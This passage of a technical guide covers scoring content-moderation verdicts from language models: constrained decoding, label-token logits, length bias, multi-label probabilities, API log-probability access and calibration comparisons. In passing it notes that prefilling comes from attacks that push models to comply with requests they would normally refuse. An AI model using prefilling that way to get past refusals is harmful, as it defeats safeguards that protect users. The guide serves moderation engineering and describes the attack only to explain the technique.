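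In their example, they asked Mixtral, an open model, for a binary string that ends in 1. Without a constraint, it complied about 90% of the time. When masking enforced a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1, only 30% of outputs ended in 1, because any string that started with 0 had to become 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through the same grammar for a model that assigns equal probability to all strings. Such a model should produce 00000 once in 17 outputs, but with masking it does so half the time.

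Computing expected future grammaticality exactly is impractical for long outputs such as programs, so Park and colleagues' algorithm estimates it by sampling repeatedly and recording how much probability leads to forbidden outputs. A classifier with a handful of labels doesn't need this estimate, because a list of labels is a simple finite grammar. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) lists finite grammars among those that allow an exact correction by enumeration. The software can compute the probability of every complete label and choose the highest, using a trie (a tree of shared beginnings) if the list is long, as the next section explains. Rejection sampling, which draws complete outputs until one is permitted, would also be exact and takes two draws on average in the example. The easiest fix is usually to choose labels that are each a single token, such as "safe" and "unsafe"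 in Llama Guard's vocabulary.

### Drafting first

Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each step as log(1/Z), the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the masked and the original probabilities. In the "not safe" example, it is 0.11 at the first step and 1.61 after "not". Summing these terms over each complete output and averaging across outputs gives the total distortion, so a format that repeatedly requires unlikely tokens can make the output very different from what the model would otherwise have written.

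In one toy example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object with an answer field. The feasible mass, which is the total probability the model gives to tokens the format allows, was near zero for the early tokens because the model would naturally have started with a sentence. It answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14, the value of x. The proposed remedy is to let the model write a free draft first, then produce the constrained output with the draft in the prompt. The draft makes the required format more probable and contains the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's share of correct and valid answers from 15.2% to 39.0%. Across six models and four datasets of mathematics and logic, the average rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

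It's unclear how much of this gain comes from less distortion, because a draft also lets the model work through the problem before it answers. The gain on a simple safety label could be much smaller.

The draft and the constrained answer can come from a single call. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) switch on the mask partway through generation, when the model produces a trigger token. An opening brace is a risky trigger because it can appear during the reasoning, so they also tested waiting for the token that would normally end the output. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to adapt models to their grammars, and reports an average gain of 9.8 points for constrained greedy decoding on three structured-generation tasks.

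### The claim that formats hurt accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with several ways of obtaining structured output, and is an influential source for many developers' belief that constrained decoding makes models worse. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% with free text and 1.8% in JSON mode. However, all its JSON-mode responses put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before working through the problem. GPT-4o mini scored 86.1% on the same task with an enforced schema and 83.1% with free text.

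In the same paper's classification results, however, JSON mode beat free text in nine of the twelve combinations of three models and four tasks. On a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% with free text and 84.9% with JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by narrowing the possible answers. That explanation is doubtful for the OpenAI and Gemini models, because the paper describes their JSON mode as ensuring only that the output was valid JSON.

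Will Kurt of .txt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software, responded to the paper in November 2024 with *Say What You Mean*. He objected that the prompts for free text differed markedly from those for structured output, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the constraint. The company has a commercial interest in the question, but later experiments largely support the objection.

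Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask, with the prompt unchanged, lowered it by another 1.6 points. Three of the four commercial models they tested lost little or nothing from the format request alone. One of these, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on the mathematics questions when a mask enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would now solve the problem, which the grammar allowed.

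The additional 1.6 points seem to contradict Nguyen and colleagues, who found that masking matched or improved accuracy under matched prompts. Two differences in method probably explain most of the discrepancy. Lee and colleagues tried to extract an answer even when the output broke the format, so accuracy gained little when the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Their mask also covered the reasoning inside the structured output, so it could change the reasoning, which the proof holds fixed. A short verdict with no reasoning inside the constraint is much closer to the proof's conditions. A mask that matches the prompt will therefore probably do little harm to accuracy on moderation labels, provided the labels are single tokens or the software compares whole labels.

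### The cost of a forced choice

A constrained classifier returns a label for every item, including items that the model would have refused to judge and items that fit no label. Compare these two messages:

| Message | P(unsafe) | P(safe) | P(anything else) | Score for "unsafe" after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary borderline message | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| A message that triggers a refusal | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

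Without a mask, the model would most likely respond to the second message with "I can't help with that", and the system could block the message or send it to a reviewer. With a mask, the message gets the same verdict and score as the first. The mask reduces the invalid-output rate to zero but doesn't make the model better at judging such messages. If the 0.02 and the 0.01 were swapped, the classifier would pass the message as safe.

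A label such as "other" or "cannot judge" gives the model a valid answer for these items. The label has to appear in both the prompt and the mask, and the two cases may need separate labels, since a refused threat and an unreadable message call for different handling. The model may still not use the label. Martella and colleagues' prompt told the models to answer "NA" if nothing on the list was a reasonable match, but Gemma 3 1B repeatedly labelled records as a waste container. "NA" was the sensible answer for the 30 of 228 records whose subjects were missing from the list, but the study's exact-match scoring could not give credit for it. An evaluation of an "other" label needs test items for which "other" is the correct answer, and it should also check how often the model chooses "other" for hard items that fit another label.

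The system can also record the feasible mass before applying the mask. In the table, it is 0.90 for the first message and 0.03 for the second, so a simple cut-off would send the second to review. For labels of several tokens, the system should record the sum of the whole-label probabilities before rescaling. In the "not safe" example, that sum is 0.50, but the feasible mass at the first token is 0.90, which would not trigger a review.

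A low feasible mass doesn't always mean a refusal. The model may have put its probability on "Unsafe" with a capital letter, or on the start of a code fence, so the operator has to check the blocked tokens to find the cause. A high feasible mass only means that the model was going to answer with a label, which may still be wrong. Reddy and colleagues use feasible mass to explain errors in mathematics and logic, so a moderation team would have to test on its own data how well it detects refusals. Letting the model write a free draft first is slower, but any refusal appears in the draft, and the system can send the item to a reviewer without asking for a label.

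## Computing a score from label tokens

To filter messages at a chosen threshold, an application needs a score as well as a label. In the simplest case, the prompt permits two labels, each a single token. The software assembles the text up to the exact point where the label belongs, including the policy, the message, the marker that opens the model's reply, and any fixed opening such as `{"verdict": "`. It then runs the network once and reads the logits of the two labels at the next position. Only the message should differ between requests.

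If a is the logit for "unsafe" and b is the logit for "safe", the token score is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(a) gives the right-hand side, which is the logistic function (the sigmoid from the first section) of the difference between the logits.

Suppose the logits are 4.1 for "unsafe", 2.6 for "safe" and 3.0 for "I", which would begin a refusal, and all other tokens are negligible. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.643, 0.143 and 0.214. Rescaling over the two labels gives "unsafe" a score of 0.643 / (0.643 + 0.143) = 0.82. The logistic function of the difference between the label logits, 4.1 − 2.6 = 1.5, gives the same score, so the logit for "I" has no effect. Some APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits, and these work equally well. Here they are −0.44 and −1.94 for the two labels, and their difference is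 still 1.5, because each log-probability is the logit minus the same constant. With more than two single-token labels, the scores are a softmax over the label logits alone.

The arithmetic is easy, but the two logits may not reflect the verdict that the model would have written.

### When the first token is not the answer

Chat models often begin with "Sure" or "I" and give their answer later. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of reading answers to multiple-choice questions from six chat models of the time. One took the option with the highest first-token probability, and the other used a trained classifier to extract the answer from the full text. On opinion-survey questions, the two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the mismatch rate was 51.4% for the same model and 9.0% for Mixtral, the lowest of the six.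 Llama 2 7B's measured accuracy was 41.0% from the text and 34.9% from the first token.

Refusals caused part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, yet the first-token method still recorded an answer to each.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two problems with first-token predictions. In misalignment, the most probable first token is not a permitted label. In misinterpretation, it is a permitted label but isn't meant as the answer, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". A moderation model could start with "Safe" and continue "Safe messages don't contain threats, but this one does".

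They propose prefilling, in which the software writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and reads the probabilities of the next token. Across eight models and fourteen benchmarks, prefilling raised each model's average accuracy by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Adding an instruction to answer only with an option helped less consistently. The table shows results for four of the models on MMLU. The top token is valid if the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is a permitted letter. Accuracy is calculated from the probabilities of the permitted letters alone.

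| Model | Valid top token | With prefilling | Accuracy | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Prefilling changed accuracy far less than validity. Llama 3.1 8B is an extreme case on SciQ, a set of science questions. Without prefilling, only 2.4% of its top tokens were valid, but comparing only the letters' logits still gave the right answer 97.1% of the time. Label logits can therefore rank the options well even when the model would have written something else, but they don't do so reliably. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on MMLU was 33.9% without prefilling and 72.1% with it.

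Cappelletti and colleagues also report calibration error on four benchmarks, and prefilling reduced it on each one for all four models in the table. On OpenBookQA, another science test, prefilling lowered Llama 3.1 8B's adaptive calibration error (a variant of ECE with adaptive bins) from 0.444 to 0.252.

In moderation, prefilling hides refusals, as a mask does. The feasible mass after the prefix is also a poor guide to refusals, because the reply already reads as the start of an answer. Cappelletti and colleagues took the technique from attacks that make models comply with requests they would normally refuse. To detect refusals, a system also needs to check the first token without the prefix.

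### Spaces, capitals and synonyms

"Unsafe", "unsafe" and " unsafe" with a leading space can be three tokens with different logits. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested the effect of the leading space on 15 open models, using prompts that ended with "Answer:" and that the model had to continue with a letter. For the answer D, the software reads the logit of "D" (token 35 in Llama 3.1's vocabulary) if the prompt includes a space after the colon, and the logit of " D" (token 423) if it doesn't.

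Treating the answer letter and the space before it as one token gave higher accuracy for all 15 models on MMLU, and the gain was statistically significant for 13. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5% to 63.9%, and its ECE fell from 2.6 to 0.5 percentage points. The largest effect on accuracy was over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. On MMLU, the change put Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which led when the space was separate. Accuracy probably improves because "Answer: D" normally splits into tokens with the space attached to the letter, so a prompt that ends in a space gives the model an unusual token sequence. However, ECE got worse for a few models, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

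A capital letter can reverse a verdict. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Token | unsafe | Unsafe | safe | Safe | anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Software that reads only the lower-case tokens computes 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 and passes the message. Adding the probabilities of each label's variants gives 0.65 / 0.97 = 0.67. This addition is valid only if each token spells the complete label. If the tokeniser splits "Unsafe" into "Un" and "safe", part of the probability of "Un" may belong to "Unclear".

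Synonyms compete for probability in the same way. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but the model puts much of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't listed. The right option can then score lower than a wrong one with a common name. In moderation, a model choosing between the labels "safe" and "unsafe" might give "harmful" 0.40, "safe" 0.35 and "unsafe" 0.15. The token score for "unsafe" is 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30, although "harmful" and "unsafe" together have more probability (0.55) than "safe".

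Holtzman and colleagues' correction is to divide the probability of each answer by its probability after a short neutral text:

score(y) = P(y | prompt) / P(y | neutral text)

If the neutral text gives "safe" 0.60 and "unsafe" 0.10, the ratios are 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.58 and 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5, so the classifier picks "unsafe". These ratios are not probabilities. On the largest GPT-3 model, dividing by the neutral-text probabilities raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on the easy set of ARC science questions from 73.5% to 63.3%. These experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-3 without further training. A current chat model with the permitted labels in its prompt probably leaves much less probability on synonyms, and measuring the feasible mass shows how much.

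### Labels of several tokens

Many labels are longer than one token, and the first token alone can't distinguish "very positive" from "very negative", since both start with "very". One workaround is to give each label a letter, although models tend to assign some letters higher probability whichever labels they stand for, a bias covered in the section on label order. The alternative is to score the whole label.

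The permitted labels form a trie, the tree of shared beginnings from the previous section. Suppose a moderation prompt permits "safe", "violent threat" and "violent crime planning", each word is one token, and the model gives these probabilities:

| Text so far | Permitted next tokens | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| (start of the verdict) | "safe" 0.40, "violent" 0.35 | 0.25 |
| violent | "threat" 0.50, "crime" 0.30 | 0.20 |
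| violent crime | "planning" 0.90 | 0.10 |

Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, set out the main ways of turning such a tree into scores. Let ℓᵢ be the log-probability of a label's i-th token given the prompt and the label's earlier tokens, and let n be the number of tokens in the label. Most rules first give each label y a score s(y) and then apply a softmax:

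p(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(y′)), over all permitted labels y′

The rules differ in how they compute s:

- Total log-likelihood adds up the log-probabilities: s = Σ ℓᵢ.
- Length normalisation divides that sum by the number of tokens: s = Σ ℓᵢ / n.
- Google's length normalisation, from machine translation, divides by a number that grows more slowly: s = Σ ℓᵢ / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.6.
- Decision-only scoring, which Cook and Song introduce, applies any of these formulas to just the positions where the tree branches, and replaces n with the number of such positions, m.

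The sibling product needs no softmax at the end. At each position it divides the token's probability by the total for all permitted tokens there, and then multiplies the results along the path:

p(y) = Π [ P(tᵢ | prefix) / Σ P(c | prefix) ], with the sum over all permitted next tokens c

For "violent crime planning", the total log-likelihood is ln 0.35 + ln 0.30 + ln 0.90 = −2.36, a probability of 0.0945. The other two labels have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175. The three probabilities add up to 0.6695, so the rescaled score is 0.0945 / 0.6695 = 0.141. Decision-only scoring omits "planning" because it is the only permitted token at its position. The sibling product is (0.35 / 0.75) × (0.30 / 0.80) × 1 = 0.175.

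| Rule | safe | violent threat | violent crime planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-likelihood | 0.597 | 0.261 | 0.141 |
| Length normalisation | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.358 |
| Google's length normalisation | 0.539 | 0.275 | 0.185 |
| Total, decision-only | 0.588 | 0.257 | 0.154 |
| Length normalisation, decision-only | 0.350 | 0.366 | 0.284 |
| Google's, decision-only | 0.546 | 0.279 | 0.175 |
| Sibling product | 0.533 | 0.292 | 0.175 |

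All seven rows use the same model outputs, but the score for "safe" ranges from 0.31 to 0.60, and each of the three labels has the highest score in at least one row. A threshold chosen for one rule therefore won't suit another.

Of these rules, only total log-likelihood preserves the model's odds between complete labels. The sibling product gives the same distribution as sampling with a mask, so it has the distortion that the previous section described for "not safe".

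The example leaves out the probability that the answer stops at the end of the label. If the list also contained "violent crime", that label could never score below "violent crime planning" on total log-likelihood, because the longer label begins with the same tokens. Cook and Song fix this by including the stopping probability in the score.

Decision-only scoring mainly saves computation. It removed 96% of the generation steps on Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries with 77 long, overlapping labels, and 92% on CLINC150, which has 151 labels including one for out-of-scope queries. The choice between these rules rarely changed accuracy much in Cook and Song's tests. A later section compares the quality of the scores.

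### Length bias

Every extra token multiplies a label's probability by at most one, so total log-likelihood tends to favour short labels. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports this bias in Llama 3.1 8B, which chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often when sorting Yahoo questions by topic.

Length normalisation produced a different error. It scores each label by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which favours labels whose later tokens are easy to predict. "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", and the model chose "Business & Finance" too often. Similarly, in the moderation tree, the 0.90 probability of "planning" raises the average for "violent crime planning" and moves that label from last place to first, although the token provides no evidence about which label fits the message.

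Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense combine length normalisation with a correction like that of Holtzman and colleagues. They compute the geometric mean of each label's token probabilities for the real input, then divide it by the average of the same quantity over five inputs with no content, such as an empty string and "N/A". A predictable ending raises both numbers, so its effect largely cancels. With five worked examples in the prompt, the combined method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average macro F1 over eight datasets from 54.2 with raw probabilities to 63.5, while length normalisation alone reached 54.7. On Banking77, the combined method raised the score from 37.8 to 59.5.

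The method did worse than raw probabilities on the two datasets with only four or five simple labels, where macro F1 fell from 83.8 to 78.0 on one and from 42.3 to 38.2 on the other. Most moderation tasks look more like these than like Banking77. The prompts also didn't list the permitted labels. With a list in the prompt, the later tokens of a label should be close to certain once the model has started it, so multiplying by their probabilities barely lowers a long label's score. This may be why the choice of rule had so little effect on accuracy in Cook and Song, whose prompts did list the labels.

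The correction also assumes that an empty input should make every label equally likely. In moderation, a model's preference for "safe" on an empty input may partly reflect how most messages are harmless. Dividing out that preference would raise the scores for harmful labels, so the threshold would have to be set again.

### Verdicts with several codes

Llama Guard may write "unsafe" followed by several category codes, such as "S1, S4". The probability of S4 at its place in that output depends on the model having already written S1. Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, compare three estimates of the probability that a category applies:

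- The conditional estimate is the probability of the code at the position where the model wrote it, given everything before it.
- The joint estimate multiplies the probabilities of all tokens up to and including the code.
- The marginal estimate adds up the probabilities of all possible outputs that contain the code, whatever comes before or after it.

Suppose each code is one token and the model writes "unsafe" with probability 0.9. After "unsafe", the first code is S1 with probability 0.6, S4 with probability 0.3, or S3 with probability 0.1. After S1, the model adds S4 with probability 0.55 and otherwise stops. After S3 or S4, it always stops. Greedy decoding therefore produces "unsafe, S1, S4".

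| Code | Conditional | Joint | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.60 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.54 |
| S4 | 0.55 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.30 | 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.3) = 0.57 |
| S3 | none | none | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

The joint estimate makes S4 look much less likely than S1 only because S4 comes later in the output. The marginal estimate puts S4 slightly ahead of S1, since the model can also generate S4 directly. S3 is missing from the greedy output, so only the marginal estimate gives it a score. An operator who wants a low threshold for one serious category needs scores for categories the model didn't write, which the other two estimates can't provide.

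There are too many possible outputs to compute the sum exactly. Praharaj and Kasundra search the tree of continuations, keeping only the most probable tokens at each step (for example, those that cover 99% of the probability) and abandoning any path whose probability falls below one in ten million. Llama Guard's tokeniser splits "S1" into "S" and "1", so they use the probability of the final token for the conditional estimate. If a tokeniser split "12" into two digits, the software would also have to check that "S1" isn't the start of "S12".

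They tested three models on 2,300 synthetic texts and on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. F1 is computed over all category decisions pooled together. AUROC, averaged over categories, measures how well the scores separate texts that violate a category from texts that don't.

| Model and test set | F1, greedy text | F1, conditional | F1, joint | F1, marginal | AUROC, conditional | AUROC, joint | AUROC, marginal |
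|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, synthetic | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.824 |
| Llama Guard 3, synthetic | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, synthetic | 0.697 | 0.704 | 0.626 | 0.738 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.934 |
| Llama Guard 2, BeaverTails | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0.442 | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.419 | 0.449 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
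| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, BeaverTails | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.809 |

The marginal estimate did best in every row. The other two estimates give no score to categories like S3 in the example, so they can't rank those categories against one another, which probably explains much of the marginal estimate's AUROC advantage. The synthetic texts were all written to violate several categories, so those results provide little evidence about false alarms on benign messages. The search also must run the network along many paths, which may be too slow for live traffic.

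A simpler design asks one yes/no question per category and takes the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", so no answer can depend on an earlier one. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, tested this on models that fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. When one prompt contained an answer slot for every label, the first slot was positive for 99.4% of texts on an emotion dataset and 100% on Reuters news. Asking separate questions removed this fault and raised macro F1 on Reuters from 10.9 to 38.2. The same scoring works with an ordinary language model, but fourteen categories take fourteen prompts per message.

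### The probability of a freely written answer

Some systems let the model write freely, add up the log-probabilities of the tokens it wrote, and use the sum as a confidence score. This sum is the log-probability of one exact string. Suppose a model writes "unsafe" with probability 0.55 and "Unsafe." with probability 0.35. A parser treats both as the same verdict, which therefore has a probability of at least 0.90, but the score for "unsafe" reflects only 0.55. A longer answer such as "This message is unsafe" would score lower, even if the total probability of the verdict were the same. A string that isn't a permitted label can also have a high probability.

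Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, used this measure in a study of 41 models that sorted user requests by purpose, without constraints on their output. They call it an approximate proxy and warn that it is sensitive to label length, so they limited their calibration analysis to one dataset, MASSIVE, whose 60 labels are mostly one or two words long. On the other datasets, the models more often gave answers that were not on the label list. The reported calibration errors range from 0.066 for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct among the more accurate models to 0.768 for SmolLM2 1.7B Instruct. These figures combine errors in the models' confidence with errors in measuring it.

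One of the models tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, used up its 20-token limit on reasoning and scored zero on MASSIVE. The probability of such an output is the probability of a fragment of reasoning, so it gives no information about any label.

### Access through commercial APIs

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every logit. Commercial APIs offer much less, and access has narrowed for some newer models.

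OpenAI's API reference lists an option to return log-probabilities with the model's messages, but it doesn't work in every mode. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers report that the original GPT-5 models return an error stating that reasoning models don't support the feature. They got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning turned off, though requests for two or more alternative tokens per position sometimes failed with a server error. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that the list of log-probabilities is empty when the API enforces a JSON schema, so a developer may have to choose between a guaranteed format and a score. These tests go up to GPT-5.4, so developers using a newer model would have to repeat them.

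Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), and Google Cloud's reference still describes the fields for requesting them. However, when J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, a reply on Google's developer forum said that the 3.X models no longer return them, by design. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer running a classifier on Gemini 3 Pro reports that requests that had worked began to fail.

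Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns the field empty. The interface gives no error, so software written for OpenAI's API could run without ever receiving a score. Anthropic's older guide explains how to prefill, or write the start of, Claude's reply, but Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 no longer supported prefilling as of April 2026.

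The token score can still be bounded when an API returns only some of the token probabilities. If it returns only the probability of the token it chose, say 0.64 for "unsafe", then "safe" has a probability between 0 and 0.36, and the score lies between 0.64 and 1. If it returns the top five tokens and "safe" isn't among them, "safe" is at most as probable as the fifth. With "unsafe" at 0.90 and the fifth token at 0.001, the score is at least 0.90 / 0.901, or about 0.999. The bounds are tight when the model is nearly certain and loose for borderline messages, where the exact score matters most.

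## Token scores, stated confidence and repeated sampling compared

When an API hides token probabilities, an application can get a confidence score for each verdict by asking the model to state one or by running the same prompt several times. Some studies have found these scores better calibrated than token scores, so developers also use them when token probabilities are available. On classification tasks, however, confidence scores that match average accuracy can still be a poor guide to which verdicts are wrong.

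### Three alternatives to a token score

Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes out, as in `{"label": "unsafe", "confidence": "85%"}`. If the confidence comes first, the model has to rate a label it hasn't written yet. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) popularised the method for chat models trained on human feedback, using a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The stated probabilities often had an ECE about half that of the models' own probabilities.

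Repeated sampling runs one prompt several times with random decoding. The most common label becomes the verdict, and its share of the samples becomes the confidence, so seven "unsafe" outputs out of ten give 0.7.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The method shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. P(True) is therefore also a token score, and it needs a second call to the model as well as access to token probabilities. They found that models judged an answer more accurately after seeing several of their own samples for the same question.

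All three methods give a confidence in the chosen verdict, so to set a threshold on harmfulness, the software has to convert a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.9 into an "unsafe" score of 0.1. With more than two labels, confidence in one label doesn't determine the scores of the others.

### Eleven models on five datasets

Cook and Song compared all of these methods on eleven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning turned off. The datasets were FEVER (fact-checking, 3 labels), SST-5 (film reviews, 5 labels), 20 Newsgroups (discussion topics, 20 labels), Banking77 and CLINC150 (151 labels). The models stated their confidence either as a percentage or on a five-step verbal scale from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident". Cook and Song converted the verbal steps to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. For repeated sampling, they drew ten outputs at a temperature of 0.5.

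The table averages results over nine of the models, leaving out two small Llama models. AUROC here measures how well the confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones, and the Brier score compares the confidence with whether the verdict was right.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, treated as 100% confident | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
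| Percentage, before the label | 0.719 | 0.618 | 0.217 | 0.241 |
| Percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Five-step scale, before the label | 0.721 | 0.606 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| Five-step scale, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Token score, total log-likelihood | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Token score, length-normalised, decision-only | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.211 |
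| Token score, letters as labels | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |
| Token score, letters as labels in JSON | 0.683 | 0.766 | 0.247 | 0.254 |

Methods that read token probabilities, including P(True), reached an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for methods that use only the generated text. However, the five-step scale had the lowest average ECE, at 0.150 when the confidence came after the label. The Safety-Flag study (see the section on measuring calibration) also found that stated confidence had lower ECE but ranked errors less well.

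The token scores were badly overconfident. Treating every verdict as certain gives an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to the error rate, 0.276. The total log-likelihood score reduced the ECE only to 0.223.

The averages also hide large differences between models. For Qwen 3.5 4B, a percentage stated after the label had an AUROC of 0.531, barely better than chance, while the total log-likelihood score had 0.786. For Gemma 4 E4B, the two were much closer, at 0.748 and 0.787. The lowest ECE for any single model was 0.053, from Qwen 3.5 9B with a length-normalised, decision-only token score. That configuration also had an AUROC of 0.793, close to that of Jev, a commercial classification model covered in a later section.

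Replacing the labels with letters preserved the ranking but lowered accuracy by about three to six points on average. The loss was under one point for Gemma 4 31B and nine points for Qwen 3 8B, so a developer would have to test the substitution on the model they use.

The sampling temperature of 0.5 probably explains much of the poor result for ten samples. This temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so if one of two labels has a probability of 0.9, its probability rises to 0.988. All ten samples then agree 88% of the time, compared with 35% at a temperature of 1. Most verdicts would get a confidence of exactly 1, whether right or wrong. Cook and Song tested no other temperature.

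None of the five datasets is a moderation task, and ranking right verdicts above wrong ones isn't the same as ranking harmful messages above benign ones. The section on reasoning before the verdict describes how stated confidence fails at a false positive rate of 1%.

### How a coarse scale gets a low calibration error

A method can give many items the same value and still have a low ECE, as long as that value is close to their average accuracy. The next example has ten verdicts, seven right (R) and three wrong (W).

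| Verdict | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | R | R | R | W | R | R | R | W | R | W |
| Stated confidence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Token score | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Six of the eight verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.8 are right (75%), and one of the two at 0.6 is right (50%). The ECE of the stated confidences is therefore 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. The token scores average 0.94, although only 70% of the verdicts are right, and their ECE is 0.27 with bins 0.1 wide.

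The token scores have a higher AUROC than the stated confidence. There are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong verdict, and the right verdict has the higher token score in 16 of them, for an AUROC of 0.76. The right verdict has the higher stated confidence in six pairs, and the two are tied in thirteen. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 12.5/21, or 0.60.

A reviewer with time to check three verdicts would find two of the three errors by choosing the three with the lowest token scores. Stated confidence is lowest for verdicts 9 and 10, but the third verdict would have to be chosen at random from the eight tied at 0.8, so the reviewer would find 1.25 errors on average. Temperature scaling could lower the token scores' ECE, but no rescaling of the stated confidence can separate the tied verdicts.

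The ECE of a verbal scale also depends on the numbers researchers assign to its phrases. If a model reported "very confident" every time and was right 72% of the time, its ECE would be 0.08 if the phrase counted as 80% and 0.23 if it counted as 95%. Some of the five-step scale's advantage in Cook and Song may therefore come from how its phrases were converted to numbers.

### Models use few of the available numbers

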